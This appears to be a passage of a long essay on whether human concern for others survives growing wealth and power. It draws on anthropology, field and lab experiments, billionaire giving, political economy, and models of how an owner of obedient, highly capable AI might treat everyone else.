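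In a commentary on Guala's article, Henrich and Maciej Chudek concede that uncoordinated punishment does not stabilize norms in small societies. Their own cross-cultural games also suggested this, since people from communities of fewer than about 50 did little or no costly punishing. But Henrich and Chudek deny that their side ever relied on this mechanism alone.

The remaining dispute is about how much punishers lose when they act together. Bowles, Boyd and two colleagues cite the Aranda of central Australia, whose elders sometimes sent young men to execute a wrongdoer. In two cases the dead man's relatives thought the execution unjustified and killed the young men who carried it out. But in six of ten foraging societies that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm examined, the group got a close relative of the offender to kill him, so that nobody would take revenge.

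In a larger sample, Boehm found reports of capital punishment in 24 of 50 forager societies. The most common targets were people who had intimidated the group, for instance through sorcery or repeated murder. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* attributes to him the view that equality among foragers is an equilibrium. On this view, foragers want to get ahead as much as anyone else, but the rest of the group is collectively strong enough to stop anyone who tries.

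### Turkana warriors

*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) provides the strongest field evidence for punishment in a large group without a government. Mathew and Boyd collected accounts of 88 recent cattle raids by the Turkana, who compete with neighbouring herders for pasture and water (Handley and Mathew). A raiding party had several hundred warriors, most of whom were not related and did not deal with each other daily. The warriors risked death for benefits that other Turkana shared, and some hung back or deserted.

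The community decides whether a man deserves the usual beating or fine, and men of his own age group carry it out. Mathew and Boyd conclude that this punishment helps sustain cooperation on a much larger scale than among kin and friends. Their evidence is what men remembered and were willing to tell. According to the study's supporting information, Mathew interviewed them in a town near the ethnic border because the risk of raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous.

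Self-interest could explain part of this behaviour. A deserter endangers the men beside him, so they have a reason to stop him doing it again, and raiders can win livestock and status. But in a force of 300, one man who hangs back barely changes the outcome, and a warrior who acted alone to punish him would bear the whole burden for a small share of the benefit.

Guala points out that Mathew and Boyd didn't measure what punishers lose. They may lose very little, since the whole age group takes part and the community has already approved. In that case, slight anger at cowards would be enough to motivate the punishment, as in Steiner's model of free riders, and both schools could claim the result. The anger is on behalf of the punishers' own people, though, and it keeps warriors in line for raids to rob and kill people from other groups.

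### Returning a stranger's wallet

According to Guala, critics of strong reciprocity usually hold that strangers in large societies cooperate in one-off encounters only occasionally unless somebody polices them. Gintis and Fehr think unpoliced cooperation of this kind is common, and cite voting, kindness to strangers and honesty when nobody is checking.

Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Lukas Zünd tested this in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Their assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, museums, police stations and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street and was in a hurry, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallet was a transparent case holding a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's name and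 email address. Some wallets also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also put $94.15 in some wallets. Employees there reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with $94.15. Most economists they surveyed had not expected the rate to rise with the amount of money.

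Concern for the owner can't explain the increase by itself. Suppose the key is worth k to the owner and nothing to the finder, the wallet holds m dollars, and writing the email takes effort worth e. A finder who values the owner's dollar at w of her own does better by returning the wallet if

wk − e > (1 − w)m.

Unless she cares about the owner as much as herself, adding money makes her less inclined to return the wallet. If w is 0.2, the smaller sum adds $10.76 to her net gain from keeping it, and the larger sum adds $75.32. For more money to make her more likely to return the wallet, another motive must grow faster than the temptation to keep it. Cohn and colleagues found in surveys that people thought keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it held more money, so they attribute much of the effect to people's wish not to see themselves as thieves.

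They also found some concern for the owner. In the same three countries, they left the key out of some wallets with money. Finders reported these wallets about 9 percentage points less often, even though the key had no value to them.

Employees may have been honest because they were afraid of getting caught. The stranger who handed them the wallet at work might come back or complain to the manager. People also expect a hotel receptionist to look after lost property, so honesty may have been part of the job. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that security cameras or the presence of other people explained the results. Even so, an employee at a counter is much less anonymous than someone who finds a wallet on an empty street, so the rates don't show what share of people would return one there.

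Other critics objected to the comparison between countries. Reporting rates ranged from about three-quarters in Switzerland to less than a fifth in China, but measuring honesty only by email counts an employee who locks the wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner as dishonest. In 2023 Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and also sent people back to ask for the wallets. Email replies were about as rare as before, but employees had kept roughly three-quarters of the wallets safe. The ranking of countries therefore probably reflects both honesty and customs about contacting strangers.

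This criticism barely weakens the comparison within countries, where the wallets differed only in how much money they held. If many silent employees were looking after the wallet, the original experiment underestimated honesty. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that people treat strangers decently only occasionally. Binmore's appeal to habit fits them better, but an employee who would lose $94 by following a habit has a fairly good reason to stop and think.

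### Following the same people out of the laboratory

Field studies have the advantage that people face familiar choices and often don't know that anyone is watching for generosity. But the researcher usually can't tell what motivates them. A fisherman who spares young fish may care about his neighbours, fear their gossip or expect them to do the same for him. Laboratory experiments can remove the gossip and future meetings, but the setting may suggest to people how they ought to behave.

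Some researchers have studied the same people in experiments and in everyday life. In their commentary on Guala's article, Bowles, Boyd and their colleagues describe shrimp fishermen in Brazil who cut holes in their traps to let young shrimp escape. Larger holes preserve the stock for everyone but reduce the fisherman's own catch. Those who contributed more in a public goods experiment also cut larger holes. In Ethiopia, researchers compared 49 groups of Bale Oromo herders who managed forests together. A little over a third of the herders were conditional cooperators in an experiment, and groups with more of them planted more trees.

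Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner ran a similar test with less opportunity for repayment. After students had played a dictator game, the researchers sent them a letter containing money that seemed to be meant for somebody else. Students who had been generous in the game were more likely to pass the letter on. They didn't know that the letter was connected to the experiment, and a selfish strategist would have had no reason to pass it on.

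Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez got a less encouraging result in 2019. They had people play several standard games, then arranged for them to be asked for help or money outside the laboratory. Behaviour in the games poorly predicted who would help. People's motives may vary with the kind of help and with who is asking, in which case no single value of w would describe anyone very well. It would then be risky to use a person's gifts in a laboratory, or even his return of a lost wallet, to predict his behaviour in very different circumstances.

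## How people behave when they gain wealth or power over others

Wealth and power make people less dependent on others' goodwill, because they can pay for or order help they would otherwise have to ask for. If people treat each other decently mainly because they need each other, they should behave worse as they gain wealth or power.

### How much rich people give

In 2015 Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy published an experiment in which clients of a Dutch bank, each with at least €1 million in their accounts, had €100 to divide. In a dictator game with a poor recipient, the millionaires gave about 70 per cent on average, compared with 28 per cent in the games Engel pooled. They gave somewhat less in an ultimatum game, so fear of refusal can't explain their generosity.

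But €100 means very little to a millionaire. Suppose the value of an extra euro halves each time a person's wealth doubles. Then a euro is worth a hundred times as much to someone with €10,000 as to someone with €1 million. A millionaire who puts a weight w of just over 0.01 on that person's welfare should give away the whole €100. A slight wish to look decent to the researchers or the bank would have the same effect.

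Billionaires' donations involve much larger sums. Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), from the magazine's Bosnian edition, estimates that the 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion to charity during their lives. That is 4.4 per cent of their wealth, down from 4.6 per cent in 2025 and 5 per cent in 2024. Over the past year their wealth grew by $1.4 trillion and their total giving by $47 billion. More than 40 per cent have given away less than 1 per cent of their wealth, and about 45 have given nothing or almost nothing. Fortune (2025) reports a similar estimate, that American billionaires gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, or 3.25 per cent of their wealth.

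Forbes doesn't count money that is still in foundations, and it can't trace every private gift. Even so, these shares are low considering how little the givers would have to go without. By the rule used for the millionaires, someone with $10 billion and a w of 0.001, who could give to any number of people who each have $10,000, would give until she had $10 million left. Someone who keeps 95 per cent of the $10 billion is acting as if her w were about one in a million.

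Most billionaires probably care about other people more than the calculation suggests, because it treats a fortune as money to spend on oneself. Many founders hold theirs in shares and would lose control of their companies if they sold them. Others distrust charities or plan to give later. The Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's fortune in life or by will, is a rough check on such plans. The Institute for Policy Studies counted 22 American signers who had died, eight of whom had met the pledge before death (Fortune, 2025). Some of the others may have given through their wills.

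Rich people differ enormously in how much they give away. Forbes estimates that George Soros has given away 74 per cent of his wealth and Warren Buffett 33.5 per cent. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his entire fortune while he was alive. He gave in secret for about fifteen years, so he can hardly have been doing it to improve his reputation during that time, and self-interest does not easily explain his giving. But if strong concern for strangers is normal, it is hard to explain why the 45 people gave almost nothing.

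### Windfalls

Billionaires are also unusual in having spent years making money, so their behaviour may not show what wealth does to a typical person. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving ordinary people a large sum. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), Ryan Dwyer and colleagues describe what 200 people did with gifts of $10,000 each from two wealthy donors. The recipients lived in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. On average they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity.

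The researchers asked half the recipients to post their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private. The two groups were similarly generous, although the researchers had expected the Twitter group to be more so. Reputation is therefore unlikely to have been the main motive, but people in the private group still had to tell the researchers what they had bought.

The donations are better evidence of concern for strangers than the larger figure, which includes presents to family and friends who may return the favour. Big Think reports that the recipients had to spend all the money within three months and had responded to an advertisement on the social media channels of TED, the conference organization. People who follow TED may be more idealistic than most, and anyone who has just received $10,000 from a stranger may feel obliged to pass some of it on.

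*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize to donate before they knew whether they had won. People pledged a smaller share of larger prizes, and pledges of the entire prize vanished, but they still promised about 20 per cent of €1,000. The number who pledged half hardly changed. It is easier to promise €200 from a €1,000 prize you might not win, so these pledges probably overstate what people would give from money they already had.

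### Social class and ethics

In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues claimed, based on seven studies, that people of higher social class behave less ethically. In one study, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers at a crossroads. In another, people led to think of themselves as high in rank took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

The psychologist Gregory Francis soon calculated that seven studies with samples of that size would rarely all find the effect, even if it is real. This suggested that unsuccessful studies or analyses had gone unreported. Minah Jung and colleagues later repeated the two traffic studies with larger samples and did not find the effect.

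Other evidence suggests that richer people are no less prosocial. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put envelopes addressed to somebody else, some visibly containing cash, through the letterboxes of rich and poor Dutch households. The rich households returned considerably more. The researchers attributed this to the financial pressure on poor households and found little difference in generosity once they allowed for it. In 2025 Junhui Wu and colleagues pooled more than 400 studies and found that people of higher social class were, on average, very slightly more prosocial.

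The claim that wealth makes people worse has therefore not held up. These comparisons don't support the prediction that people stop caring about others as they become less dependent on them, but they are a weak test of it, because a Dutch household with a good income still relies on its neighbours, its employer and the police.

### Leaders with more followers and more options

Power over particular people is more relevant here. Many psychologists have studied it by asking participants to remember or imagine having power, but participants can easily guess how such an experiment is supposed to turn out. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used real money instead. They randomly assigned 162 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers who were in the same room and had no say.

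A leader with one follower could leave the payoffs at 220 points for herself and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points to bring the follower 20, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from him. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by taking 180. In groups with three followers, the total taken was the same, but the followers shared the loss. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader chose to take points.

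| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Twice as many leaders took points in the most powerful position as in the least powerful one. Followers always lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained, so leaders who only weighed their followers' total payoff against their own would have behaved the same way in all four versions. They would have taken points if they valued a follower's point at less than 5/6 of their own. Bendahan and colleagues think power makes people less uncomfortable about breaking social norms.

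The same results could occur even if the leaders themselves did not change. A single follower loses 60 points, while each of three followers loses 20. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, β measures how much a person dislikes being ahead of others. With the payoffs from Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, a leader takes points from one follower if her β is below about 0.43 and from three if it is below 0.6. A leader with a β of 0.5 would therefore take points, and look corrupt, only in the larger group. The fourth option also triples the reward for taking, so someone who feels equally guilty whatever she takes might refuse 50 points and accept 150.

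The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 per cent chose taking points. The researchers announced the results to everyone. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after another five they got the fourth option.

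Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader wouldn't take points, 19 per cent of those who gained power took none in the last ten rounds, compared with 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same. The estimated probability that a leader took points in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 per cent as leaders gained power, and stayed at about 14 per cent for leaders whose power didn't change.

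Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them against the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, but this result came from a fairly small sample and a complicated statistical model, so it needs replication.

Followers could not reward or punish leaders in either experiment. Leaders with more power could gain more, or spread the harm across more people, but they were no less dependent on their followers than other leaders were. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people take more when power gives them more to gain, but they provide little evidence about how people change when they stop needing others.

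### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed an evolutionary explanation for why power corrupts. An ancestor who became chief could leave more descendants by taking extra wives and giving his own children more meat. But he could not become chief by announcing that plan, and people are imperfect liars. Selection would therefore favour a man who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt and that he himself would serve the tribe. It would also favour his finding power so pleasant, once he had it, that he behaved much like the man he had replaced.

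The young rebel in this story sincerely wants to help his people. Natural selection has given him that wish, along with a capacity to enjoy power that he has never had occasion to notice. In the models of reputation, selection could not act on how Ann would behave once she was independent. But if some of our ancestors did gain power, selection could have favoured a concern for others that weakened when they gained it.

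It is uncertain how often our ancestors gained enough power over others for natural selection to favour abusing it. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian. Boehm reports that foragers sometimes killed men who tried to dominate them, which would have favoured restraint, or at least caution. According to the anthropologist Laura Betzig, rulers of the early empires kept enormous harems, but those empires are only a few thousand years old. A simpler explanation is that people learn from experience what they can get away with, and someone who gets away with more each year may need no special adaptation to become a tyrant.

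Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the tendency. He once felt a rush of pleasure on realizing that he could write an unfair account of a reporter who had treated him badly, but he resisted it. He concludes that people who know about the temptation should look for ways to avoid seizing power rather than trust themselves to rule well.

The alternative view is that power reveals motives people already had. Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, is its best-known advocate. Johnson voted against civil rights bills for two decades in Congress, where he depended on Southern voters and colleagues. As president, he pushed through the most important civil rights law in a century. Caro takes this as evidence of a compassion that Johnson had long been unable to act on. But by then Johnson also faced a national electorate and a powerful protest movement, so his incentives had changed too.

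Some experiments fit Caro's view. Bendahan and colleagues cite a study in which people with a weak moral identity became more self-interested when they had power, and another with similar results for people who think of relationships as exchanges. Their own result on honesty fits less well, since the honest leaders seem to have deteriorated about as much as the others. A direct test would be to give leaders power, take it away, and see whether they then behaved worse than at the start. If power merely reveals motives, they should go back to their old behaviour.

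A leader whose kindness fades when he gains power and one who was only pretending to be kind will both exploit the people under their control, so the difference may not matter much to those people. It matters more when choosing leaders, because past conduct is a much better guide if power only reveals the character a leader already had.

### Giving people the vote to avoid a revolution

Governments often treat people well even when those people have no obvious power over them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2000 that European elites gave poor people the vote to avoid revolution. They argue that the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for instance after a bad harvest or a lost war. The elite can offer money at such a moment, but it can't credibly promise to keep paying, because it will have no reason to once the danger has passed.

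Suppose that concessions are worth 10 a year to the poor and that a revolution would bring them 4 a year for ever, after the damage it caused. Their discount factor δ is 0.9. If the elite pays only in years of crisis, and a crisis comes in any later year with probability q, the poor do at least as well by staying quiet when

10(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ 4,

which means when q is at least 1/3. Frequent crises make temporary payments enough, since the poor expect another payment soon. If crises come less than once every three years, the poor should rebel while they can. The elite's remedy is to extend the vote. The poor can then vote for 10 every year, which is better for them than a revolution, and the elite keeps more than it would in a revolution.

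Britain in 1832 fits this account fairly well. Earl Grey's government defended the Reform Act as a way to prevent revolution, and Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the agricultural riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers. But the Act mostly enfranchised men with some property. Women's suffrage is harder to explain this way, because few governments expected women to overthrow them.

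The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratizations since 1800 and concluded that theories in which rulers deliberately share power could explain at most about a third of them. In roughly two-thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it by mistake, for example by calling an election they expected to win. Those cases don't support the idea that elites gave up power out of kindness, but they also show rulers failing to find the strategy that was best for them under the model.

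### Needing many supporters

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, applies to both dictators and democrats. In the theory, every ruler needs the support of a group called the winning coalition to stay in office. The coalition's members come from the selectorate, the larger group of people who have some say in choosing the ruler.

A hypothetical ruler has $100 million, which he can divide among his supporters or spend on roads and clinics worth $10,000 to every citizen. If he needs 100 supporters, each would get $1 million, so they prefer the cash. If he needs 500,000, each would get only $200, so they prefer the roads and clinics. In the second case, he provides for the whole country, including people whose support he doesn't need, without caring about any of them.

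The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler draws his supporters, determines how much he can keep for himself. If he picks 100 supporters from a million candidates, a supporter who helps a rival take power has only about one chance in 10,000 of a place in the next coalition, so the ruler can keep his loyalty for much less than $1 million. If the coalition needs half the selectorate, a deserter has an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition, and the ruler must spend more to keep him.

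Bueno de Mesquita illustrates the theory with Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. In Belgium he needed broad support, and the country extended the vote and passed laws to protect workers. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed only his officials and soldiers. To force villagers to collect rubber, they took hostages and mutilated and killed people. Because Leopold ruled both places, the comparison holds the ruler's character constant. Racism is an alternative explanation, but Bueno de Mesquita points out that Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese ruler who also relied on a small coalition, plundered the country too.

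Leopold needed Congolese labour, but this didn't protect the people who supplied it, because they couldn't refuse. A powerful person's need for others protects the people he depends on only if they can withhold what he needs.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also found that countries with larger winning coalitions provided more public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that much of this evidence disappeared when they controlled properly for democracy. The idea may still be correct, since democracies need large coalitions, but it is hard to separate the effects of coalition size from those of a free press, courts and the other things that come with elections using these data.

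### Rulers with oil

A government that sells oil needs few workers and can do without taxes, so its rulers need their people less than most rulers do. If the equilibrium account is right, they should spend little on the public unless something else forces them to.

After companies found large oil reserves in Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, the country's average income rose to the level of some European countries. President Teodoro Obiang's family became extremely rich, while around one child in ten still died before the age of five. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its governments saved the revenue for the public. Selectorate theory predicts both outcomes from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Norwegian politicians needed just as many votes after the discovery as before.

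The Gulf monarchies are more puzzling, since their citizens have few political rights but get free schooling, health care and subsidized housing. Fear explains part of this. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending. But Gulf rulers also spend heavily in quiet years. They may be insuring themselves against unrest, or acting on religious and family obligations they take seriously. They are much less generous to foreign labourers, who do much of the work and whom they can deport.

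Statistical comparisons are less clear than these examples. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil revenue grew. Countries that depend on oil may have had weak institutions before they started producing it.

### Generosity that nobody forced

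Some governments have made large sacrifices for people who could neither vote for them nor threaten them. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then used its navy against other countries' slave ships for sixty years. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign took nearly 2 per cent of national income a year and about 5,000 British lives. Politicians had a selfish reason to support it, since abolitionists were well organized, but the abolitionists had little to gain. The politicians' support was therefore part of a domestic political equilibrium, but the demands they were meeting came from the abolitionists' prosocial motives.

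Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, was heir to the chieftaincy of a people on whose land prospectors found diamonds. Just before the discovery, his government had transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state, and it spent much of the diamond revenue on roads, schools and clinics. He faced regular elections, but his party won them easily, so fear of losing seems unlikely to have kept him honest.

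The king of Bhutan, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, went further and gave up absolute power. He abdicated in 2006 and arranged for parliamentary elections, although many of his subjects begged him not to. He may have wanted to spare his dynasty the fate of the monarchy in nearby Nepal, which was collapsing at the time. If he acted out of real concern for his subjects, that concern had sharp limits, like the altruism towards one's own group in Choi and Bowles's simulations, because his government had driven out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people in the early 1990s.

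Such cases don't show how common benevolent rulers are, because historians notice these rulers for being unusual. The record of bad rulers is skewed too. Most people who reach the top of a state or a company worked hard to get there, often against ruthless competitors, so they may have cared less about others to begin with. Hereditary monarchs avoid some of this selection, but they grow up expecting obedience.

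Every ruler on record has had rivals, and has needed people to grow food, guard the palace and collect money. Rivals make rulers treat some people better and others worse. Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people shot in 1937 and 1938, many of them because he suspected they might one day side with his enemies. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would lose this reason to kill people and his reason to keep supporters happy.

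## Predicting how an owner of very powerful AI would treat everyone else

Rulers have always needed other people to work and fight for them. A person or small group that owned obedient AI might be secure without that help, if the AI could do all the work and fighting. Nobody can observe such an owner yet, so predictions have to come from models and from the behaviour of people who depended more on others.

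### What other people can threaten

Suppose the owner shares an amount s with everyone else each year. If he stops, they retaliate by striking, rebelling or refusing to trade, and from the following year on he loses L a year. With a discount factor of δ, stopping saves him s/(1 − δ) in total and loses him δL/(1 − δ). He therefore goes on sharing only if

s ≤ δL.

If L is 100 and δ is 0.9, other people can get at most 90 a year from the owner. If they needed ten years to organize, they could get at most about 35, because he gives less weight to a loss that far away. There are also equilibria in which he shares less or nothing. When L is zero, the limit is zero however patient he is, because his minmax payoff, the lowest that others can force on him, is his whole income.

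*The benevolence of the butcher* explains why L might fall to zero. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not to his kindness. In an industrial economy, machines multiply what a worker can produce, so the people who own the machines still need workers, and they also need customers. AI that replaces workers could end both needs. In the essay's scenario, 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the strikers' labour, and revolts would fail because robot soldiers would never hesitate to shoot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a universal basic income funded by a tax on capital, but the essay objects that this would rely on the owners' benevolence.

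The argument is sound if the owners have exclusive control of obedient machines that can do everything. But people could lose their leverage before L reaches zero. If retaliation hurts those who carry it out, and everyone knows the year it will stop working, sharing unravels from that year back to the present, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. People would do better to use their leverage early to gain something lasting, as the European poor gained the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

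One of the essay's suggestions would keep L above zero. Every citizen would hold part of a cryptographic key without which nobody could give the AI an order. Thousands of people acting together could then stop the machines. According to the essay, it is hard to design such a system so that no single person can freeze the country, and the system would probably work only within one country.

The formula covers sharing, but an owner can also take from others. He has a selfish reason to seize any land or energy that he wants and they can't defend. If they have nothing he wants, he has no selfish reason to help or harm them.

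### What weak concern would be worth

Now suppose that nobody can threaten the owner but that he cares a little about other people. He divides his yearly income between his own consumption, c, and gifts to everyone else, g, so as to maximize

ln(c) + a·ln(g).

The logarithms mean that each doubling of his consumption adds the same amount to his satisfaction, and a is the weight he puts on gifts. His satisfaction is highest when giving away one more dollar would add as much to it as spending that dollar on himself, so 1/c = a/g. He therefore gives away a share a/(1 + a) of his income.

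With a = 0.01 and an income of $100 trillion a year, roughly what the world economy produces now, he gives away $990 billion a year. That comes to about $124 for each of 8 billion people, or 34 cents a day. His gifts grow in proportion to his income, so if his income doubled every year, each person would get more than $10,000 a year within seven years. The table shows the same calculation for more generous owners.

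| Share given away | a | Per person, at $100 trillion a year | Per person, at $10,000 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 0.01 | $124 | $12,400 |
| 4.4% | 0.046 | $550 | $55,000 |
| 10% | 0.11 | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| 80% | 4 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second row uses Forbes' estimate for the 400 richest Americans. It is only a rough guide, because Forbes compares lifetime gifts with present wealth, and those gifts don't go equally to everyone on earth.

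The model treats the rest of humanity as a single good cause. An owner who cared about each person separately, and added up his concern, would be far more generous. If he put a weight of one in a million on each of 8 billion people, a would be 8,000, and he would give away almost everything. Billionaires know that hundreds of millions of people are poor and still keep about 95 per cent of their wealth, so most of them evidently don't add up their concern this way.

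The formula also assumes that other people have nothing, which makes the first dollar he gives infinitely valuable. If their combined income is Y and his is W, he gives (aW − Y)/(1 + a), or nothing if Y is at least aW. With a = 0.01 and W = $100 trillion, he gives nothing if other people earn at least $125 a year each. An owner like this would relieve only the most extreme poverty until he became much richer.

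### Where the money might go instead

Gifts grow with wealth in this model only because each extra dollar the owner spends on himself is worth less to him than the last. But he might have a project whose value to him per dollar doesn't fall as it grows, such as prolonging his life or filling galaxies with copies of himself. Suppose he turns to it once his ordinary consumption reaches $1 trillion a year. From then on, he values each extra dollar more in the project than as a gift, so with a = 0.01 his gifts stay at $10 billion a year, or $1.25 per person, however rich he becomes.

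He may also care about status. If he puts a weight b on being richer than ordinary people, giving to them narrows the lead he values, and the share he gives falls to (a − b)/(1 + a). He stops giving once b is as large as a. Rivalry with other owners reduces his gifts less. If he cares as much about outspending those owners as about his own consumption, his gifts fall by about half. Owners might also compete to be the most admired benefactor, which would raise their gifts.

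He could give most of the money to a favoured group. If he gave nine-tenths of the $990 billion to 10 million people of his own nation or religion, they would get about $89,000 each and everyone else would get about $12 each. This would be a mild version of the group loyalty in Choi and Bowles's simulations.

Rivals could also make generosity dangerous. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that double every year if they reinvest everything. If one gives away 10 per cent of each year's growth and the other gives nothing, the first has only 36 per cent as much as his rival after 20 years. If he gives away 1 per cent, he has 90 per cent as much. So small gifts are much safer than large ones, unless even a slight lead is enough to win a war. Competition between owners would benefit ordinary people only if those people could do something for one side that its machines couldn't.

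Abundance would let an owner help or harm others while giving up little. An owner who enjoyed other people's suffering, or wanted revenge on some group, would put a negative weight on their welfare, and with L at zero, nobody could deter him from harming them.

### Whether concern would outlast dependence

The hopeful calculations assume that a stays above zero after the owner stops needing people. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, suspects it might not. He has suggested that altruism is a mask evolution made people wear, which they drop once they have enough power. He points to Mao Zedong, who struck people as sincerely idealistic in his youth, and to the early Chinese Communist Party, which seemed eager to learn about democracy and freedom from the West. Both went on to abuse power on a huge scale.

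Mao's career is weak evidence that leaders feign concern for others until their power is secure, because his power was never secure. He had rivals in the party and needed the peasants' grain. His record fits three explanations equally in that he could have been pretending from the start, gradually lost his concern for others, or kept believing that his policies would help people.

Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, doubts that most people are evil. He thinks they mostly do harm as a by-product of getting something they want, such as meat, or because they don't care enough to help. To predict what people would do with great wealth, he looks at what consumers buy, since consumer goods and services make up most of the economy. He has seen no strong case that people become more altruistic as they get richer.

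Dai replied that billionaires consume a smaller share of their income than other people do. He asked why someone who owned a large part of a solar system couldn't satisfy 99 per cent of his selfish desires with less than 1 per cent of it, though he worried about status goods. This is a good argument that selfish consumption has a limit, but it doesn't show that the rest would go to other people. So far, billionaires have kept most of the money they don't spend.

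Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. He discusses a case in which people choose someone to become superintelligent, by running a copy of that person's mind on a computer. Habryka thinks the chosen person would usually have good game-theoretic reasons to share the future with those who could have been chosen instead. He also thinks such reasons have given humans deep instincts for justice and fairness, which have a decent chance of growing into real care for others. He attributes much of the harm people did in the past to scarcity.

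Habryka's argument can be reconstructed as a bargain. If a thousand people have an equal chance of becoming the owner of $100 trillion, almost all of them would rather agree in advance to take $100 billion each than gamble on getting all or nothing. But once one of them has won, he can keep it all. Binmore's theory of fairness requires a bargain to remain an equilibrium after people learn who they are, and this one doesn't if L is zero. The winner will then share only if he would keep a promise he could safely break. So Habryka's hope depends on the instinct for fairness, which is real but varies a great deal with the situation, as dictator game experiments showed.

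Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts that game-theoretic equilibria help explain human cultures. But he points out that they wouldn't make an AI care about humans if it didn't already. The same should be true of a human owner. Reciprocity and reputation may have produced concern for others over many generations, but an owner who suddenly no longer needs other people will start with whatever motives he already has.

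Byrnes also thinks that human movements draw on several innate drives, including compassion, justice, spite and the enjoyment of power over others. Which drive prevails depends partly on personality, and human nature may not determine it. He adds that people are especially likely to adopt the habits and preferences of those they admire. If an owner admired only other owners, the norms of that very small group could determine how he treated everyone else.

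### Would secure power make people better?

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it published a debate on how dangerous it would be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people. Both would prefer that nobody built powerful AI, or that it followed human morality in general rather than one person's orders. They disagree about what to expect if it is built and does obey one or a few people.

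cousin_it argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them and were less accountable. Leopold II exploited the Congolese because he wanted their labour, but not needing people's labour may be no better. The early United States had no need of Native Americans, and it went badly for them. An owner might have so much territory that he could easily spare some for his favourite creatures, but he might prefer new ones of his own design to us. Even a well-meaning owner could impose his religion or ideology on everyone. cousin_it expects owners to insist on AI that never second-guesses them, which would leave them free to drift towards thinking of other people as less important or less real.

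Herd thinks that history is a poor guide because no past ruler was safe. Many risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost power. Competition for power made them worse, and they did much of their harm out of greed or ignorance. An owner with obedient AI would have no rivals to fear, could make everybody rich with a single order, and could learn the truth by asking. Herd writes that secure power "probably purifies". He thinks nearly everyone wishes others more good than ill, and he expects an owner like that to become kinder over decades or centuries of reflection. He puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, but stresses that he is very uncertain.

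Herd is right that the cruelty of insecure rulers can't show what a secure one would do, but this also means he has no historical example of the improvement he predicts. Bendahan and colleagues' experiments are a partial test. The leaders in them were already safe from punishment, yet they took more when they had more to gain. This counts against the idea that safety alone makes people kind, but not against Herd's point about abundance, because an owner who already had everything would gain much less by taking.

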